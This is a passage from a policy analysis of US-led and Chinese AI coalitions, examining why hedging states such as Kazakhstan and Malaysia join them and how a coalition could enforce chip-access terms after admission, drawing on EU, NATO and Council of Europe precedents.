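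China showed no public displeasure at Kazakhstan's earlier signature in Washington. On 17 July President Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at an AI conference in Shanghai and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. So the expected damage to ties with the rival (L) was probably small when Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica. C was probably small too, because the Declaration imposes no enforceable duties. When both are small, a state can join for a modest or doubtful reward. Kazakhstan's choice is therefore good evidence that loose terms attract a hedging state, but little evidence about strict ones.

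### The draft letter

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted an undated letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The Jerusalem Post reprinted the report as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" rather than "merely a membership subscription", and rules out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", and the Chinese embassy objected to politicising trade and technology.

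Washington had apparently not sent the letter by 9 November 2026. An opinion article in the Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), states that the letter "has not been sent" but gives no source. There are no known reports of any government receiving it. The State Department might have delivered a version privately, but a letter to 35 governments would have been hard to keep secret, especially after its draft leaked.

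If Washington did send the letter, it would turn a very loose declaration into an agreement with an exclusivity condition. Kazakhstan's outside option would then include whatever WAICO is worth. L would rise too, because resigning from an organisation that Xi had just launched would offend Beijing much more than never having joined. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, quotes the political scientist Zamir Karazhanov, who thinks that Kazakhstan is unlikely to give up AI cooperation with China and that much depends on how far Washington is prepared to go.

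The threat has practical limits. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* that Pax Silica is non-binding, and the Declaration contains no procedure for expelling anyone. Washington could stop inviting Kazakhstan to meetings or leave it out of joint projects, but it would then risk losing minerals it wants. Doing so would also contradict Helberg's rejection of a "purity test" for partners.

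The draft leaves room for a compromise because it rules out only initiatives whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The Times of Central Asia argues that the main issue is what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO. Promising to share data centre designs or to favour Chinese suppliers might endanger American chips, but attending meetings on AI standards need not. If Washington defined conflict by such commitments, Kazakhstan could keep both memberships and refuse particular duties.

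Kazakhstan did not publicly respond to the draft and kept working with both sides. On 2 October Kazakhtelecom, Firebird's Kazakh venture and a third company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. In November Tokayev and the king of Jordan hosted a summit on AI and security in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration that month, but this was probably not a punishment, since all ten signatories had joined Pax Silica by February.

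The leak may have deterred other Pax Silica signatories from joining WAICO. WAICO had 34 signatories at the end of July and 38 founding members by November, but Kazakhstan is the only Pax Silica signatory known to have joined. However, it was also the only one that had joined before the leak, when there was no threat to deter the others, so most of them may never have wanted to join.

### Malaysia's brief turn to Huawei

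Malaysia offers some of the best evidence for the critics, because it faced conditions on American chips without a special partnership to make them more attractive. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set a national cap on those chips. On 19 May 2025, a few days after Washington said it would drop the rule, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026, along with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Teo presented Malaysia as the first country to deploy such chips on a national scale.

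Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. Malaysia's trade ministry later described the project as private, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in the country. Washington had warned the week before that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, took the announcement as proof that Chinese suppliers were ready to fill any gap the United States left.

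The project's 3,000 chips were only about 2% of the number that Megaspeed reportedly imported into the region, so they would have added to Malaysia's American supply without replacing it. Malaysia's quick retreat suggests that it found the alternative unattractive once using it put American chips at risk. Washington achieved this by making the alternative worse rather than by offering a larger reward.

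Malaysia also tried to develop its own supply of chips. In March 2025 it agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, so that local companies could develop their own chips. The deal does not include a factory, so a Malaysian company would still need a manufacturer such as TSMC to make an advanced chip. Developing chips locally may create jobs and bargaining power, but it does not yet give Malaysia a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

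Malaysia then moved closer to American terms, starting with its export permits of July 2025. In October it signed a trade agreement with a mild exclusivity condition, which let the United States restore tariffs if Malaysia made a new trade deal with a country that threatened essential American interests. In November, China's commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns" about the agreement.

Washington mainly raised C for Malaysia and lowered the outside option, without increasing B. Malaysia has so far complied without much enthusiasm, including in its response to the chip rule of November 2026. This contradicts a simple prediction that conditions send states to China, but it does not show that conditions attract them either. A government may comply because it has no good alternative this year and still put money into finding one.

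### Eighteen days without the best models

In June 2026 governments saw how quickly the United States could withdraw access to AI. On 12 June it ordered the US company Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

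Anthropic said the government had not explained its national security concern in detail, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was delaying legitimate defensive work.

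On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed limited use of Mythos 5 by government-approved organisations and trusted partners. Four days later, the government lifted the restrictions on both models. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

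The original order made no exception for allies. British and Japanese users lost access along with everyone else, even though their governments had signed the Pax Silica Declaration on its first day. Kazakhstan signed while the models were still unavailable. The trusted partners in Lutnick's exemption seem to have been selected organisations, and no known document links them to the "trusted partners" in the Declaration. A hedging state could conclude that neither a signature nor an alliance guaranteed access, but the quick reversal suggested that Washington did not want to lose foreign customers for long.

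Conditional access lowers p, the chance that a state gets the benefit and keeps it. Because the access can be revoked, it also makes a second supplier more valuable, even to a state that is happy with the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American models are worth 100 a year to a state, and that a sudden cut-off would do 60 in damage because hospitals and offices depend on them. The state can keep a less capable model ready on its own computers for 4 a year, which would reduce the damage from 60 to 10.

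| Chance of a cut-off in a year | Expected value without a backup | Expected value with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97 | 95.5 |
| 20% | 88 | 94 |
| 40% | 76 | 92 |

The backup is worth having once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 8%. The state would still use American models every day, so the risk of losing access makes it hedge rather than leave. An exclusivity condition that barred the backup would make the state worse off by 6 a year if the chance of a cut-off were 20%, and by 16 if it were 40%. Each sudden withdrawal of access therefore makes exclusivity harder to accept, because it raises the chance of a cut-off that the state expects.

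A member's backup could be an American open-weight model instead of a Chinese one. Kazakhstan's two flagship Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights published by the American company Meta. Nobody can switch off a copy that Kazakhstan already holds. If good American open-weight models are available, a coalition can ask members to avoid Chinese ones without leaving them with no backup. The coalition could also reduce the need for a backup by promising notice before it ends access, except in a defined emergency.

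Chips already in a country normally keep working even if the supplier refuses the next licence. A state that fears interruption should therefore value chips on its own soil more than an equally powerful service from abroad. This may partly explain why the Emirates and Kazakhstan want large data centres instead of relying on subscriptions, though both also hope to earn money by selling computing power.

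### What China can offer instead

China's offer is much stronger in models than in chips. Reuters notes that Chinese open-weight models have gained rapidly on the closed systems of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Xi has promoted them to countries that cannot afford or easily obtain American systems.

China may not keep offering its best models so freely. Haidar also reports that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some of them. Existing copies would keep working but fall behind newer models. A state that left an American coalition for Chinese models could then face the same problem with a different supplier.

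Huawei is the main Chinese alternative for chips. According to plans it published in September 2025, its Ascend 950 chips perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 and less than a quarter of the B200's. Huawei can connect more chips to make up some of the difference, but the buyer then needs more electricity and space. Software written for Nvidia chips also has to be adapted before it runs well on Huawei's.

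Supply is another limit. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US export control official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. The planned Kazakh data centre alone would use 100,000 processors. Huawei's output has presumably grown since, but Chinese companies will probably get priority while Beijing discourages imports from Nvidia.

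A hedging state therefore gains most by combining the two sides' products, for example by running Chinese open-weight models on American chips. Kazakhstan already draws on both countries' technology. Washington has leverage when it attaches security conditions to chips, because the alternatives to American chips are poor. It has less when it tells a state which models to use or which meetings to attend. Such conditions are the most likely to drive a hedging state away, and they can deprive it of a useful Chinese product without making any chip safer. Washington's leverage over chips would also weaken if Chinese chips improved or became more plentiful.

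### Opposition at home

A government can also lose support at home by joining. As part of Pax Silica, the Philippine government agreed to develop a large industrial hub in New Clark City. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that the site would cover about as much land as 3,000 football fields and could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. That is enough for 600,000 people if each uses 150 litres a day at home.

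More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Farmers, students and activists fear shortages of water and electricity and the displacement of hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. These burdens belong in C, but the people who would bear them neither negotiate the agreement nor expect to profit from it. A government may therefore join because the deal looks good for the country as a whole, then find that it cannot build what it promised.

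The protests do not necessarily favour China, since a Chinese-financed data centre would also need water and electricity. San Francisco and Oakland both paused new data centres in October 2026, and concern there about the industry's demands has nothing to do with choosing sides. But protesters in Manila also gathered outside the US embassy, and their network opposes the coalition by name. When a project carries a coalition's label, anger about land and water can turn into opposition to the country's alignment with that coalition.

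A coalition could reduce this burden by making early projects smaller, paying for new water and power supplies, and requiring the consent of displaced communities. It should not count a hub as a benefit to the host simply because it brings investment, since the jobs and tax revenue may go elsewhere while local people live with the site. Nothing suggests so far that the protests have moved Manila towards Beijing, but they could make it a slower and more cautious partner.

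### Why the cases cannot settle the cause

The Emirates and Malaysia both accepted more American conditions over time, and Kazakhstan joined both sides when neither made it choose. This pattern fits the idea that scarce chips attract hedging states, but three cases are too few to establish it. If each state had an even chance of moving closer to Washington for reasons unrelated to chips, all three would do so one time in eight. The cases are also not a random sample, because they are prominent partly for having something the United States wanted, whether money, minerals or a large data centre industry.

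These governments had incentives other than chips. The Emirates depends on the United States for defence, and Malaysia wanted lower tariffs. Kazakhstan has long tried to balance its powerful neighbours by building ties with distant countries, so it might have signed the Pax Silica Declaration even with no prospect of more chips. Nobody can observe what these governments would have done if Washington had sold them the same chips without conditions, or offered none.

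The order of events rules out some explanations. The Emirati company G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers two years before Pax Silica existed, so the coalition cannot have caused that decision, though chip licensing may have. Indonesia helped found WAICO in July 2026 and came under the new US licence requirement only in November, so the requirement cannot have caused it to join. Earlier American policy might still have made joining more attractive.

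The period is also short. Pax Silica is a year old, WAICO is less than five months old, and most WAICO signatories have apparently not ratified its agreement. A state that intends to switch to Chinese hardware would need years to build new data centres and rewrite software. Compliance in November 2026 could therefore be the first stage of lasting alignment, or a way to keep receiving chips while the government develops an alternative.

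Decisions that require a sacrifice would provide better evidence. If Washington sent the letter and Kazakhstan left WAICO to stay in Pax Silica, it would be making a sacrifice, as G42 did when it dropped Huawei. If Kazakhstan left Pax Silica instead and still received chips for Ekibastuz, other hedging states would learn that they could refuse exclusivity without losing much.

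## Holding members to their terms after admission

A state accepts a coalition's conditions to get in, so admission removes much of its reason to keep them. Suppose a state values membership at 100, of which 70 arrives at entry and 30 comes later, and it puts the burden of keeping the rules at 40. A candidate will accept that burden because it would otherwise lose all 100. A member can lose only the 30 still to come, so it gains by breaking the rules even if the others are sure to find out.

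Admission may also give a new member a veto, which it can use to protect itself and its allies from penalties, or trade for leniency. The European Union faced both problems with Hungary.

### Hungary's veto and the EU's money

Hungary joined the EU in 2004. After Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, his governments tightened their control over the courts and the media. The EU's most severe penalty for such conduct is suspending a state's voting rights under Article 7 of its treaty. European Movement Ireland explains that national leaders must first agree unanimously that the state has seriously and persistently breached EU values. Ministers can then impose the penalty by qualified majority. The accused state has no vote at either step, but a single ally can block the penalty by voting against it at the first.

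Hungary had an ally in Poland, whose government had faced the same Article 7 procedure since 2017. The European Parliament opened Hungary's case in 2018. Ministers had held nine hearings by November 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure* (2025). They never sent Hungary a recommendation, although the procedure allows it, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Article 7 flash report* (2026). Neither country's case reached the stage of sanctions.

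The EU has found it easier to withhold money than to act under Article 7. Since 2021, a budget rule has let it freeze payments to a member whose legal failings endanger EU funds. A freeze needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In December 2022, governments froze €6.3 billion intended for Hungary, with only Hungary and Poland voting against, according to Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* (2026). Poland could have blocked a finding under Article 7 alone, but it could not block the freeze. Both governments had held up the EU's entire budget in 2020 over the proposed rule, and gave way after other leaders agreed to delay its use. A coalition that has no such rule when a member misbehaves may have to bargain with that member to get one.

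| Date | What happened to Hungary's money | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Governments froze funds under the budget rule | €6.3 billion |
| December 2023 | The Commission released funds it had held back under a separate rule on courts | €10.2 billion |
| End of 2024 | Part of the frozen €6.3 billion expired | €1.04 billion |
| End of 2025 | Another part expired | €1.08 billion |
| October 2026 | Governments released the rest | €4.2 billion |
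| November 2026 | The Commission largely cleared a payment from the EU's pandemic recovery fund | Up to €10 billion |

Each year's share of the frozen money expires if the freeze lasts two more years. The EU first enforced such a loss at the end of 2024, according to Fortune (2025). It came to about €110 per inhabitant.

The Commission approved the €10.2 billion payment on 13 December 2023, the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine and €50 billion in aid. He left the room while the other leaders approved the talks, and in February he dropped his veto on the aid. Some members of the European Parliament suspected a trade, which the Commission denied (Zsiros, *EU court challenges controversial €10.2bn payment to Hungary*, 2026). Hungary had openly linked its votes to EU money, but the freeze had also produced some reform. Hungary had passed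 a judicial reform in May 2023 and had changed how its supreme court assigns cases shortly before the payment was approved (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023).

The Parliament sued, and in February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the EU's top court, recommended that the court annul the release of funds. Her opinion does not bind the judges. She argued that the Commission may pay only once the required reforms are in force and officials are applying them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026). A coalition could apply the same test before it releases chips.

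After 2023, Hungary's talks with the Commission stalled over foundations that ran many of the country's universities and had politicians on their boards. Telex reports that the government planned to use its veto over the EU's next seven-year budget to win "reparations" for the money it had lost.

Péter Magyar won the April 2026 election after promising to bring the EU funds home. In May he and the Commission agreed on terms for €16.4 billion, and over the summer the Hungarian parliament amended more than 100 laws (Zsiros, *Hungary says it has met all conditions*, 2026). Hungary also agreed to phase out the foundations and to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which pursues fraud involving EU funds (The Brussels Times, *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms*, 2026). In November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions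 for the recovery money (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

The EU froze money for Hungary for more than three years, but Orbán did not accept its main demands. The freeze gave his opponent a popular promise, though voters had other reasons to want a change, and it gave the new government a reason to legislate quickly. The 31 August deadline probably helped too, because the recovery fund was closing and the Commission could not easily extend it. Slovakia changed course in a similar way after Mečiar, but it was still a candidate then and had no veto to bargain with.

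The Article 7 case is still open, although the freeze has ended. Closing it requires the votes of at least 480 of the Parliament's 719 members, and a decision may not come until early 2027 (Genovese, 2026, *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*). In September, Hungary still had not repealed a law that restricts children's access to material about homosexuality. A parliamentary delegation that visited in October saw many positive changes but still had concerns (Karóczkai, 2026, *Az EP-delegáció szerint sok pozitív változás történt Magyarországon, de maradtak még aggályaik*).

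### Romania, Bulgaria and Cyprus

Romania and Bulgaria joined the EU in January 2007, before they had finished reforming their courts and police. The EU therefore attached a Cooperation and Verification Mechanism to their membership. The Commission reported regularly on four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria, on matters such as high-level corruption and organised crime. For the first three years it could also use safeguard clauses, for example to let other members refuse to recognise the two countries' court judgments, but it never did. The Commission closed the mechanism in September 2023, more than 13 years after those clauses had expired.

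The penalties that hurt Bulgaria and Romania most came from outside the mechanism that monitored them after they joined the EU. In 2008 the European Commission froze several hundred million euros of Bulgaria's EU funds over fraud and mismanagement, and Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million. From 2011, the Netherlands and other members also kept both countries out of the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks, citing the Commission's critical reports on corruption. The two countries became full Schengen members only in January 2025. Schengen membership was a large reward that the EU could withhold after admission, but both countries had met the technical conditions by 2011 and could fairly complain that members had added new ones.

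Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors won convictions against several former ministers and a former prime minister. But from 2017 a new government tried to weaken the corruption laws, which set off huge protests. The chief anti-corruption prosecutor lost her post in 2018. Bulgaria made slower progress under similar monitoring. The monitoring reports seem to have helped officials who already wanted reform, but to have given the EU little power over governments that did not.

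The EU gave up its leverage over Cyprus before the country joined. Turkish troops have occupied the north of the island since 1974. Greece threatened to block the whole eastern enlargement if the EU left Cyprus out, and in 1999 EU leaders decided that Cyprus could join without settling the dispute. A week before entry in 2004, 65% of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted a United Nations plan to reunite the island, and 76% of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. Many Greek Cypriots objected to the plan's terms on troops and property, but they also knew that Cyprus would join however they voted. The internationally recognised government, which Greek Cypriots run, then gained a veto over Turkey's application. If a coalition wants a candidate to settle a dispute, it has to keep that condition in place until the settlement is signed.

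### Did new members slide back?

Most of the states that joined with Hungary kept their commitments at first. Sedelmeier's *After Conditionality* (2008) examined how well eight eastern European states followed EU law in their first four years as members. Nearly all of them had better records than nearly all of the older members, whereas states that had obeyed only to get in should have breached the law more often after joining in May 2004. Levitz and Pop-Eleches, in *Why No Backsliding?* (2010), found that reform slowed after entry but did not generally reverse. They attribute the lack of reversal partly to the new members' dependence on EU money and trade, and partly to their citizens' new opportunities to work and travel in the West.

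Both studies cover the years before Orbán's 2010 victory and before a new Polish government began to remake the courts in 2015. Sedelmeier's data also include only breaches that the Commission noticed and pursued. Together with the later cases, the early results suggest that routine rules last after admission because the officials who apply them stay in their jobs, while rules that limit a government's own power are much easier to lose. By this reasoning, a chip registry would probably last, but customer checks might not if they made a politically connected data centre lose its best client.

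### Groups with no way to expel a member

NATO's treaty lets members leave but has no procedure for expelling them. In July 2019, Turkey received the first parts of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that operating it near the F-35 fighter would help Russia learn how to detect the jet. Five days later, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. Turkey had planned to buy 100 of the jets, and Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for them. NATO did not run the programme, so Turkey could not veto its own removal.

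Removing Turkey from the F-35 program was easier because its first jets were still at an air base in Arizona, where Turkish pilots were training, and the United States kept them there. But Washington had to spend more than $500 million to find other suppliers for the parts Turkey had made. The removal protected the jet's secrets, but it did not change Turkey's policy. Turkey went ahead with the Russian system, and three years later it still had a veto over Finland and Sweden joining NATO.

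The Nuclear Suppliers Group had less success with China, which supplied more reactors to Pakistan after joining in 2004. China had told the other members that it had already agreed to build a second reactor at Chashma, and they accepted this as an earlier commitment. It then built two more at Chashma, which began operating in 2016 and 2017, and two larger ones near Karachi, which followed in 2021 and 2022. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began in December 2024.

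The group's full-scope safeguards rule would normally forbid such sales, but China argued that its older agreements with Pakistan covered them. The United States disagreed, but China could veto any ruling against itself. Washington had also weakened its own case by pressing for India's waiver in 2008. The Chinese-built reactors are at least under IAEA inspection. An AI coalition could prevent such disputes by making each newcomer list its unfinished contracts before entry, with quantities and end dates, and treating anything unlisted as a new sale.

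### Russia and the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, can expel a member by a two-thirds majority of its governments. It suspended Russia, a member since 1996, on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia announced on 15 March that it was leaving, and the other governments ended its membership the next day.

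The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, but its members had been much more hesitant about a milder penalty. In 2014 its parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's vote over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contribution of about €33 million a year in 2017, and in 2019 the assembly restored the vote, although Russia still held Crimea. An AI coalition that depends on a member's money or minerals may give way under similar pressure.

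Russia's expulsion also ended some of its duties. The European Convention on Human Rights stopped applying to Russia on 16 September 2022, so people there cannot take the state to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it has done since. The court still rules on earlier events, but Russia refuses to carry out the judgments.

Organisations rarely remove members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) identified 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. According to Good Authority, 387 of these were withdrawals and the other 101 were suspensions that took place between 1939 and 2022. That is an average of about 1.2 suspensions a year across the 534 organisations in the data. Almost 70% of suspensions followed political backsliding, such as a coup or serious election irregularities. Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s and peaked in 2013.

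Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that geopolitics and an organisation's own rules help explain why some members that backslide are suspended and others keep their places. In an AI coalition, a member that supplies chipmaking machines would probably be less likely to be suspended than one that only buys chips, even for the same breach.

Suspension on its own probably does little to change a government's conduct at home. Leaders who took power in a coup would lose far more by giving it up than by being excluded from meetings. Suspension may do the government more harm indirectly, if donors and other organisations add their own penalties. Records of suspensions could understate its influence, though, because they omit governments that backed down when others threatened to suspend them.

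Some states leave after a suspension. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger quit the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, after it had suspended them over coups. They may return, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawals are often temporary. But even a few years without inspections could be too long for a coalition that protects chips.

### What a chip supplier can still withhold

Unlike the jets in Arizona, most exported chips are in the buyer's possession, so a supplier cannot easily recall them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a coalition has promised a member 100,000 chips, which it can deliver all at once or in four yearly batches of 25,000. Each batch is worth 250 to the member beyond what it pays. The member could also rent chips to barred users and earn 50 for every batch it holds, with a 50% chance that the coalition would find out and cancel all remaining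 deliveries.

| Delivery | Chips in the country | Chips the coalition can still withhold | Gain from cheating | Expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Batches, year 1 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 50 | 375 |
| Batches, year 2 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 250 |
| Batches, year 3 | 75,000 | 25,000 | 150 | 125 |
| Batches, year 4 | 100,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

If all the chips arrive at once, the member has no deliveries left to lose, however good the inspections are. Delivering them in batches gives the member a reason to comply for two years. In the third year, it gains more by cheating than by complying, unless the coalition raises the chance of detection above 60%. After the last batch, the member is in the same position as if it had received all the chips on the first day.

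The coalition can avoid this by continuing to deliver chips. If a member retires its chips after four years and the coalition always promises the next three batches, the member never holds more than 100,000 chips and is always due another 75,000. Its gain from cheating stays at 200 and its expected loss at 375. This works only if the member believes the later batches will come.

Delivering chips in batches also gives the member less computing power. Over four years it gets 250,000 chip-years instead of 400,000, a loss of 38%. If the chips in the last two batches are 2.3 times as powerful, as the B200 is relative to the H100, the total rises to the equivalent of 347,500 and the loss shrinks to 13%. A member may accept batches more readily if the later ones contain newer chips.

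Refusing spare parts would take much longer to hurt a member. If 5% of its chips fail each year and it cannot replace them, 100,000 chips become about 81,000 after four years. By contrast, a supplier can end cloud services and access to models within hours, as the United States did with two models in June 2026, but this would also harm hospitals and companies that had nothing to do with the breach. Holding back the next generation of chips is probably the best first response to a serious breach, since it disrupts the government's plans without shutting down existing services.

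Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews a digital licence. A coalition could then disable chips it had already delivered. Nvidia rejected built-in "kill switches" in 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Hedging states would also hesitate to run hospitals and ministries on hardware that a foreign government could turn off.

### From review dates to expulsion

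A coalition needs penalties that are stronger than a complaint but milder than expulsion. Before it admits any members, it should decide who can impose each penalty. The table shows one possible arrangement, in which the accused member never votes on its own case.

| Tool | What the member loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Nothing, unless the review finds a breach | Independent assessors |
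| Expiring rights | Access that the coalition does not renew | Independent assessors |
| Deposit | Money it paid in at entry | An arbitrator, up to a fixed limit |
| Loss of vote | Its say in the coalition's decisions | Two-thirds of the other members |
| Demotion | The benefits of its level | Two-thirds of the other members, after assessors confirm a breach |
| Suspension | All benefits for a time | Two-thirds of the other members |
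| Expulsion | Membership | Three-quarters of the other members |

The chip supplier could still refuse a licence at any point. A single government can go further, as the United States did when it threatened, in its chip rule of November 2026, to move countries to a less favourable export group. But members will find a penalty easier to accept if it follows a procedure they agreed to.

If a member's rights expire unless renewed, the member needs a decision to keep them, and its critics no longer need one to remove them. Article 7 failed because Hungary's critics needed every other government's agreement to act. In an AI coalition, chip access could end every two years unless assessors confirmed that the member still qualified. Renewal should not require a unanimous vote, because any member could then demand a favour for its consent. Hungary did this with EU sanctions on Russia, which expire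 every six months unless all 27 governments renew them.

Deadlines for correcting a breach also need some flexibility. In its review of a proposal to permanently withdraw EU funds from offending governments, CEPS (2026) warns that the Commission might hesitate to open a case if no government could meet a rigid one-year deadline. It suggests allowing extensions to two or three years. That is too long when chips are leaking, so a coalition could pause new deliveries immediately and allow the extra time only for changing laws.

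A deposit can make up for a weak delivery schedule only if the gap it has to cover is small. In the third year of the batch example, the expected loss from a breach is 25 less than the gain. With a 50% chance of detection, a deposit of a little over 50 would close that gap. In the fourth year, the member would need to have more than 400 at stake, which exceeds the value it places on one and a half batches. Few governments would deposit that much, and poorer ones couldn't afford to.

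A member that mainly wanted chips loses little when the coalition takes away its vote, but doing so protects the coalition's other decisions while a dispute continues. Demotion and suspension put more of what the member values at risk. Assessors should decide when the member has met the conditions for its return, because under a consensus rule a single hostile member could block that return.

Expulsion can leave the coalition worse off than the breach did. An expelled state keeps its chips, no longer has to admit inspectors, and has no future deliveries to lose. Supply contracts should therefore keep the duties on resale, rental and inspection in force for as long as the chips work, whether or not the buyer remains a member. A newly expelled government may ignore such a clause. The coalition would have a better chance of keeping inspectors in the country if it continued to sell spare parts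 for as long as the inspectors could do their work.
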